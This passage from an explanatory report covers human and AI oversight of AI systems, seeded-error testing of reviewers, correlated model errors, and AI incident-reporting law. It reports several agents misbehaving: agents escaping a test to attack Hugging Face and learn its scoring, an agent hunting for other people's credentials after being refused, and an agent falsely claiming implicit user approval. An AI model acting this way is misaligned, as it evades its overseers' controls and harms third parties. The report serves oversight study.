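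These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and to 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a company may keep selling new units of an exempt model as long as the design stays the same.

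The Act sets a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, in which a system identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The hospital evidence on double checks gives some idea of how well this rule might work.

The rule requires both people to confirm the match, so either can block it without persuading the other. In this respect it is better than what happened on Felicity's ward, where Nurse 2 had doubts about the dose but an answer from her colleague was enough to settle them.

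The word "separately" rules out some priming, but probably not the most important kind. Even if the two people never speak to each other, both start from the system's claim that the two faces belong to the same person. According to an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both may work for the same organisation and one may be the system's operator. An operator who has already accepted the match in order to pass it on is not making a fresh judgement.

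The two people are also likely to make the same mistakes. A face recognition system searches for the most similar face, so its false matches tend to be lookalikes, which anyone would find hard to tell apart. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. At a correlation of 0.5, about what the nurse trial implied, both would confirm 12%. The second person would still reduce wrong confirmations, but by half as much as if the mistakes were independent. The two would probably do better if the rule required one of them to check something other than the pictures, such as whether the matched person could have been in that place at that time, but it does not.

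The rule may also apply less often than it seems, because EU or national lawmakers can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most obvious users of such systems. For most other high-risk systems, the Act does not require a second person.

Compliance with the broader oversight duties will be hard to judge. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that regulators would struggle to prove automation bias, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. The causes of automation bias also do not fit the Act's division of duties between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it. The same reviewer may have to cope with a confusing screen, which might be the provider's fault, and an impossible workload, which might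 be the organisation's.

### What seeded errors can show

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer exists, has had training and can press a stop button. The students in the robot experiment would have met all of those conditions. Testing whether reviewers notice mistakes requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and the most direct way to know is to plant errors.

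Seeded errors are safer at a review gate than at a bedside, because the gate can show the reviewer a false command and discard it even if the reviewer approves it, as Anthropic's test did.

The main difficulty is that a small test proves little, even if reviewers get a perfect score. If reviewers miss a share *m* of errors, the chance that they catch all of 60 seeded ones is (1 − *m*)^60. For a miss rate of 1%, this is 55%, so a perfect score would be unsurprising. For a miss rate of 5%, it is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So a perfect score makes a miss rate above about 5% unlikely, but it cannot distinguish 1% from 3%, or show that the rate is zero. The usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of seeded errors:

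| Seeded errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If reviewers miss one of the 60, the upper limit rises to nearly 8%. A company that wants to show its reviewers miss fewer than one dangerous action in a thousand would need them to catch all of about 3,000 seeded errors, which is probably more than a small team could manage.

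Seeded errors also allow a rough estimate of how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the seeded errors and find 40 real ones. If the real errors are as easy to catch as the seeded ones, there were about 50 real errors in total (40 ÷ 0.8), and reviewers missed about ten. A hospital can use the same reasoning to estimate unreported harm from a sample of charts.

A test with seeded errors can overstate how well reviewers catch real ones, because its designers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Suppose reviewers catch all 60 seeded errors, which seems to show that they miss at most 5% of errors. If a fifth of the real errors are of a kind nobody planted, and reviewers miss 60% of those, then they miss at least 12% of real errors overall. Using real past failures as seeds would help, because those errors are known to occur.

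The frequency of seeded errors also matters. If one output in 20 contains a seeded error and only one in 1,000 contains a real one, reviewers will expect to find something and look harder, so the test will overstate how well they would do without seeding. The extra attention may still improve safety if the company keeps seeding.

### Changes that might help

The most obvious remedy for priming is to have reviewers answer before they see what the AI system proposes. A doctor could write down a diagnosis before opening the chatbot, and an inspector could search the board before the robot's marks appear. The support for this comes mainly from outside AI, from the rail experiment and the nurse trial on independent checks. The robot experiment is the closest to a direct test, because the students working alone saw no marks. They found more of the five defects, but they also had no robot partner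 to rely on, which may explain part of the difference.

Working out an answer before seeing the AI system's takes time, and it makes little sense when the task is one the reviewer could not do or would not want to, such as writing a thousand lines of code. A lighter version might still work. Before reading an agent's commands, a programmer could note what the task should touch, such as two files in one folder, and then look for commands that touch anything else. This would at least give them something of their own to compare with the commands. The suggestion is an inference from how nurses catch errors, and it needs testing on programmers.

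The evidence for individual feedback is stronger. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system stopped loafing when they expected to learn their own results. The study used a laboratory simulation, not a modern AI system, but participants did have to catch a machine's failures. A review gate could give feedback immediately by telling reviewers that a command they had just approved was planted as a test and what was wrong with it. Each person in Anthropic's test saw only one dangerous command, so the test did not measure whether people improve after learning that they missed one.

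A company should be careful about ranking reviewers by their results. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average will usually catch between six and ten on a test with ten errors. If managers punish reviewers who catch only six, they will mostly be punishing them for bad luck, and reviewers may respond by rejecting anything that looks unusual.

The idea of requiring approval less often, and for riskier actions, comes largely from hospitals. The intensive care trial and ISMP's advice to double-check only a short list of drugs support it. Under this approach, a coding agent might ask before deleting shared data or publishing something, but not before editing a file that the programmer can restore. The fall in detection from 17% to 5% during Anthropic's sessions fits this approach, though it does not come from a comparison of users who received many requests with users who received few.

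Those figures also suggest that cutting the number of approval requests would not be enough. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so most would still get through if fewer requests only restored people to their early performance. The remaining requests would also need to be easier to judge, for example by showing who owns a job or how many files a command will delete. Any list of risky actions will omit some dangerous ones, so a company would also have to review a random sample of the actions that ran without approval.

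### Objections to the hospital comparison

Speed is the most obvious difference. Nurses double-checking a child's medicine in Michigan took nearly ten minutes, most of it spent finding a colleague. An agent can propose dozens of commands in that time, so giving each one the same attention would cancel most of the benefit of having an agent. The hospital results therefore look optimistic as a guide to AI, since nurses had far longer for each check and still missed errors. Software has a compensating advantage in that a programmer can often run a command on a copy of the data first or undo it later, which nobody can do with an injection.

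AI systems also fail in ways that reviewers may not recognise. Nurses know about tenfold overdoses and drugs in similar packages because hospitals have seen these errors for decades. In another case from its internal log, Anthropic describes an agent that was refused access mid-task and began searching configuration files for credentials belonging to other people or other tasks. Each step looks like ordinary problem-solving, and a reviewer who approves commands one at a time may never notice where they are leading. Experience should help, but new models may fail differently from the ones reviewers are used to. A set of seeded errors will become outdated for the same reason.

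Finally, an AI system can make its output persuasive. A comment of only five words reassured Felicity's nurses. An agent can give a fluent, specific reason for every command, and the reason may be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an agent claiming that an action "is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Such a claim can persuade a tired programmer even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

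One response is to hide the explanation until the reviewer has made a first judgement, as in the answer-first method. But the explanation may contain something the reviewer needs, such as why a file has to be deleted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For that review to help much, they will need a way to check the agent's account other than reading it.

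## AI systems as second checkers

A programmer with no time to verify an agent's account could have another AI system check it. How much that helps depends largely on which errors the second system misses. A human colleague tends to miss errors that people in general find hard to spot, and a machine might catch some of those. But an AI system checking another AI model may have learned from much the same text and make the same mistakes. The best measurements of people and machines checking the same work come from breast screening, where two radiologists traditionally read each scan.

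### The Swedish screening trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, on scans that scored 8 or more, marks around suspicious areas. The software therefore determined how many radiologists read each scan and also primed them with its own assessment.

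The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the trial's detection rates and reports that AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44.2%:

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
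| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was its main aim.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation, because most of the extra cancers found with AI support would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Finding the extra cancers early may have helped the women, but some of these cancers might never have harmed them.

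Still, AI support did at least as well as a second radiologist on every measure in the table, with 44% less reading. Radiologists' total workload would fall by less than that, because reading a scan takes under a minute and they have other work. A Norwegian study, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, found that even halving the reading would have a low to moderate effect on their total workload.

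### When the machine reads separately

The trial cannot show how far the software and the radiologists miss the same cancers, because the radiologists saw the software's results. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, come closer to showing this. They took old scans from 45,602 women at two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google system. The first readers had made their decisions years earlier, without the system. Pairs of readers then arbitrated whom to recall for more tests, mostly in cases where the two decisions differed.

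| Women flagged | Two people, before arbitration | Person and AI, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer diagnosed between screenings | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| No cancer | 8.7% | 11.8% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, a person and the AI together flagged more than twice as many of these cancers as two people did. Flagging extra scans at random would have added about 3 percentage points to each cancer row, but the AI added 17 and 21. The comparison is biased towards the AI because it includes only cancers that the original readers and arbitrators had missed. Across all cancers, including those found at the original screening, a person and the AI flagged 65.4% before arbitration, compared with 55.7% for two people.

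Arbitration removed nearly all of that advantage, leaving 49.2% against 48.0%. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 whose tumour location was on record, so dismissing those warnings was understandable. The arbitrators also correctly dismissed 2,307 false alarms, about 25 for every cancer they dismissed. A second checker with different weaknesses is of limited use if nobody can tell which of its warnings are correct.

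The extra arbitration also used up some of the time saved. The two centres would have needed 46% fewer readings but 53% more arbitrations, and Warren and colleagues estimated net savings in reading time of 36% and 44%.

Some direct evidence suggests that people and AI systems tend to miss different kinds of cancer. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers missed by either the AI or the human readers, but not both. Those the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. The sample is small, but two radiologists seem unlikely to differ so clearly in the size of the cancers they miss.

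### How often AI models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models, on questions with four options, pairs agreed 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Across 349 models, on questions with more options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

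A checker that answers the question itself and compares the results will pass any mistake it also makes. But the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong doesn't show how often both are wrong. Chance is also a low bar for comparison, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Two people who were both wrong would probably also agree more often than the third of the time expected by chance.

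Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, which allows for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the questions and would share a wrong answer on another 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. It is 0 for unrelated mistakes and 1 for complete agreement. (The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.)

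Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that CAPA, a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap, rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers. They also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key, and the graders favoured models similar to themselves. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). Similarity still predicted the grades after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, though this does not prove that it caused them.

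### Studies from 2026

Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical method that used the correlation between each pair of models predicted that all of them would fail only 2.3% of the problems. Some of the 17 could be errors in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong. If they are not, the result supports Eckhardt and Lee's doubt that correlation coefficients can describe shared failures.

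In a smaller group of 15 models, Chen found that errors on one mix of questions correlated at 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Switching developers seems to make errors only slightly more independent.

Adding more models does not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes held about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli's comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes, so colleagues may be more independent of one another than models are. That comparison is rough, because the correct answer was defined as the majority view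 of 100 people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used the same correlation formula as for two nurses. They trained simple classifiers to judge claims true or false from the internal activity of 15 models, then counted the false claims that both members of a pair accepted. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

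According to the formula, if two checkers each miss 20% of errors, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each checker's miss rate to 15% reduces that share to 6.8%. A company that picks a less accurate checker because it comes from another developer may therefore miss more errors.

### Which differences between checkers help

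A checker from a different developer is still better than a model checking itself. Across tasks such as maths, logic puzzles and factual questions, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that checking improved the accuracy of accepted answers least when a model checked its own work and most when the checker came from another model family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, with medical images, every model tested was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even though it wasn't told whose they were.

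Giving the checker new evidence may help more. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that an AI reviewer that sees only the code, without a statement of what the code should do, is checking the code against itself. Two nurses who compare a syringe with a wrong prescription have the same problem. Even the same model can be a useful checker if it has new evidence. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), it can look up a source or do a calculation that it skipped the first time, and it can focus on one claim instead of the whole task.

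Using different formats can also make two AI outputs less likely to share a mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. On one benchmark, when two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 10.1% of the time if they were in the same formal language and 5.7% if they were in different ones. On another benchmark the drop was smaller, from 25.2% to 21.9%.

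Using different programming languages did not make failures independent in Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which people separately wrote the same missile-defence program. This time coding agents wrote it, in three programming languages, and 48 versions passed an initial screen of 200 tests. They then ran all 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many versions contained the same geometric error. They used the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle.

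Taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that reduction came from outvoting one version that failed 10,469 times. The other versions averaged about 173 failures each.

Running the code exposed the shared mistake because Ron and colleagues had a correct program to compare the results with. Like a barcode scan, this mechanical test does not depend on what anyone expects to see. But a small number of tests can miss rare failures. The faulty programs, excluding the very bad version, failed on about 400 inputs in a million on average, and a program with that failure rate would pass 200 random tests about 92% of the time. Tests also cannot catch a mistake in the specification they are based on.

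### Whether reviewers relax after an AI check

The students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them missed more defects than those who worked alone. Radiologists may also miss more when the first reader is an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI found 83.6% of cancers as first reader and humans found 84.3%. A radiologist then read second and made the final decision, which raised the share to only 85.2% after the AI but to 90.7% after a person.

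One possible explanation is that the second radiologists relaxed. Another is that they may have learned to distrust the AI because it raised many more false alarms than the human first readers, and so dismissed some real cancers too. The study also used a set of scans with far more cancers than usual, which could change how radiologists read them.

Wrong advice can mislead even experts. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Those figures do not show how well they would have done without a suggestion.

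Other radiologists seem willing to overrule AI. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, software flagged 1,345 scans for an extra look. Senior readers recalled only 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer, and most of the extra readings took no longer than usual. But an alarm shows the reader where to look, so dismissing a false one is easier than noticing a cancer the AI missed. A relaxed reviewer is therefore most dangerous when the AI has wrongly cleared something.

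AI reviewers can also check less when told that errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model as a reviewer of drafts and recorded how often it looked up the figures in them. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups. The model made about seven fewer lookups per draft when the instructions gave the share of drafts with errors as 3% instead of the true 30%. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up the relevant line, so it missed errors only when it skipped that lookup. The instructions also penalized lookups, so skipping some was a sensible response to the false error rate. A company could prevent this by requiring the lookups regardless of the expected error rate.

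Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the answer-first method by hiding the AI's results from radiologists, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. One radiologist and the AI together found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists (interval from no difference to 9% more). Screening programs can therefore keep the two readings separate and still get the saving from replacing one radiologist.

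## Incident databases and reporting rules for deployed AI

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that penicillin once made her throat swell, and the AI system taking notes leaves this out. Months later, another doctor relies on the record and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. Before anyone can learn from this, somebody has to notice that the earlier note was incomplete, recognise that an AI system wrote it, and file a report. Somebody else then has to investigate, get the software changed and warn the other hospitals that use it.

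Hospital reports go through the same stages, and many harm events never get past the first three. This allergic reaction could easily be lost too, because the second doctor sees an ordinary-looking record with no allergy listed, and the first doctor may never hear about the reaction.

### AI errors inside hospitals

Errors in AI-written notes seem to be common. In a discussion reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, said its evaluations of AI note-takers had found multiple errors in each patient encounter. Some drafts left out critical information from the conversation, and others included things that did not belong. He called the number of errors "staggering" but did not say how many could have hurt someone.

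Doctors are supposed to review the draft and correct it before it enters the record. Ratwani also described simulations in which doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, and 75% missed an error in the draft and so could not have reported it.

Ratwani said that staff who do see that something is wrong may blame something other than AI. Nicoleta Economou, who leads the evaluation of AI at Duke Health in North Carolina, said that patients and staff may not even know when AI is influencing care. Felicity's nurses had similar trouble with ordinary software. When they saw a surprisingly high dose, they thought about haematology rather than the prescribing screen.

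MedStar and Duke both want staff to log AI problems in the reporting systems they already use. MedStar's system has a way to mark a possible AI safety issue, though Ratwani called it "a weak solution". Duke, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a flag for incidents that involved one. Reviewers who understand AI then help to investigate. Using existing systems is sensible because busy staff are unlikely to learn a second one for a kind of incident they rarely recognise. But a flag can only label incidents that someone reports, and hospital reporting systems miss much of the harm.

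Duke also has a separate inbox for AI problems that do not affect safety, though it may be hard to know in advance which problems those are. Felicity's ward also had a separate log for software faults, but it achieved little.

Reporting is also a poor way to deal with very frequent errors. If 50 doctors each see 20 patients a day and every AI note contains two errors, the hospital has 2,000 errors a day, far more than staff will report or a safety team could read about. Comparing a random sample of notes with recordings of the consultations would measure the error rate better. MedStar is planning regular tests of its AI tools, modelled on a US programme that tests hospitals' prescribing software.

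A single report about AI can still be unusually valuable. When one nurse makes an arithmetic error, the next will probably get the sum right, but Economou pointed out that a fault in an AI system may recur across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it. If an AI note-taker regularly omits allergies that patients mention late in a consultation, one good investigation could prevent thousands of errors.

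### Device reports and public databases

Some medical AI counts as a medical device in the United States. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Ratwani and colleagues read 429 of these reports about devices that use AI. About 25% described a problem that might have involved the AI, and another 35% did not contain enough information to tell.

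The FDA's reporting rules suit devices that break. A program that misses one cancer in five may be working as its manufacturer said it would. A hospital could therefore regard a missed cancer as expected performance, much as it might regard a bleed as a known complication. AI note-takers generally fall outside the device rules.

Outside medicine, the best-known collections of AI incidents depend on volunteers and the press. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes three that filter and publish cases submitted by the public: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched an AI Incident Monitor in 2023. Its software searches the web for news about AI incidents and classifies what it finds. The AI Incident Database also relies heavily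 on news articles, which are often the only evidence outsiders have.

These databases therefore mostly contain incidents that a journalist heard about and found interesting. Wei and Heim mention a $25.6 million AI-assisted fraud and a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Both make good news stories, but a missing allergy probably does not unless the patient dies or sues. Hospital reports have a similar bias towards falls and away from blood clots.

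The number of entries is also a poor measure of how often AI goes wrong. Nobody knows what share of incidents the databases capture, and a single entry might describe one fraud or a fault that affected 10,000 people. A rise from one year to the next could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it or that journalists are paying more attention.

Incident databases are still useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur. A company could use them to choose seeded errors for its reviewers, for example. But Wei and Heim say that the databases often lack the information needed to learn how to prevent a failure, and that industry and government have not supported them enough. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. By contrast, a US directory of dam incidents draws on several federal programmes, professional organisations and dam engineers,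 who know much more about why a dam failed than someone relying on news reports would.

### What the law requires

AI developers have more of this information, but no US federal law clearly requires them to report when an AI agent breaks out of its restrictions, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The main US reporting duties come from the states.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law is partly meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad policies, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose information that the state can use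 to check their claims and write better rules later.

Developers must report *critical safety incidents*, of which the law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
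- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last kind can be a near miss. The others require harm, and mostly physical harm.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both laws define an incident essentially as California does but give developers only 72 hours to report one. New York's act also created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the law, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

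The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report *serious incidents*. These include death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect in 2027 | In force |
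| Must report | Critical safety incidents | Essentially the same | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable public authority | DIGIT | The EU's AI Office |

The AI Act also separately requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national regulators. The deadline is normally 15 days, and shorter for the most serious cases. The EU has postponed its main rules for these systems until at least December 2027, so this duty will probably matter little before then.

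None of the state laws would do much about the missing allergy. The patient was injured, but it would be a stretch to say that anyone had lost control of a model. The model's developer might not know about the injury, since the hospital may have bought the note-taker from another company that built it on the model. Most failures of deployed AI are probably covered by neither the public databases, which depend on an incident becoming news, nor the state laws, which cover only extreme events at a few companies.

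### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

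Hundreds of agents escaped a test and attacked another company, a serious failure by ordinary standards. But California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Nobody seems to have been killed or injured, which rules out the two kinds of incident that require death or injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The closest category is deception to get around controls. A secret message board might qualify, but someone would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, that the test was not designed to provoke this, and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. A company's lawyers could dispute all three points.

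The law is meant to produce evidence, and it does that worst here. A break-in that injured nobody can still show how agents escape and which controls failed. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition used in the three state laws. AI agents could therefore keep escaping for a year without California receiving any mandatory reports about it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, told Mission Local that Newsom should have chosen the original bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

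The EU's rules worked somewhat better. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, because it arguably did not cause any of the harms that make an incident "serious". The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. If another company did not report a similar break-in, the AI Office might have trouble proving that the company had broken the law.

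*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, identifies further weaknesses at the later stages. The EU does not require an independent outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The investigations of the Hugging Face break-in were voluntary and produced concrete lessons, but GovAI says their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

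Matias and Zhang report that soon after the break-in, developers identified similar earlier cases at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The inspector general's reviewers likewise found unreported incidents when they searched American patients' charts, so an organisation may have received no reports because it has not looked for incidents.

### The federal guidance on control incidents

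In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on such incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the isolated environments in which companies test AI models. The agencies call advanced AI "super intelligence", but the document is less futuristic than that term suggests.

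NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards may be explicit or implicit, and they may set the limits of the task or keep humans in charge. NSA (2026) gives examples such as an agent bypassing network restrictions, moving sensitive data where it should not be or exploiting a software flaw to gain access.

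An event can be a control incident without harming anyone. The break-in easily fits this definition, and would have even if the agents had escaped their test environment but never reached Hugging Face. A *control near miss* is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. In a hospital near miss, the patient escapes harm but the error has usually already happened. A control near miss comes one step earlier, because an agent that breaks its restrictions has caused a control incident even if it hurts no one.

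If the agent that tried to delete someone else's computing job had succeeded, the deletion could have been a control incident, provided it counted as significant. If a review gate had stopped the agent, the attempt would probably have been a near miss.

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, the agencies do not treat this as the primary cause of a control incident. This keeps the category focused on agents that go wrong by themselves, but investigators may need to know the cause before they can classify an event. Hospitals have the same difficulty with "known complications". Reporting events before classifying them would be safer.

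The definition also leaves out ordinary mistakes. An AI note-taker that omits an allergy has not broken any restriction, so this guidance does not cover the most likely way for AI to injure a hospital patient.

The ten practices cover five stages of managing an incident:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
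| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and secure them. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the damage and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The guidance advises companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. For technical controls, it recommends giving agents only the access their task requires, restricting their network connections to an approved list where possible, and preventing them from communicating outside intended channels. Most of these controls would count as strong remedies on the scale used for hospital investigations. The guidance also tells companies to give agents clear instructions about what is off limits, but this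 is closer to emailing nurses a reminder, and relying on it alone would be unwise.

Companies should run drills to prepare their staff, decide in advance how to score the severity of incidents and near misses, and set up a channel for outsiders to report them. The channel matters because the victim of a break-in may notice it before the company whose AI agents did it.

The biggest weakness is that it is all voluntary, including notifying the government. The severity scores also need more work, and without them two companies could disagree about whether the same event was "significant" enough to count. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting the institute held in May with more than 400 people. It lists collecting evidence, sharing incident information and dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. The missing allergy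 would have got lost at these same points.

### Four proposals for better reporting

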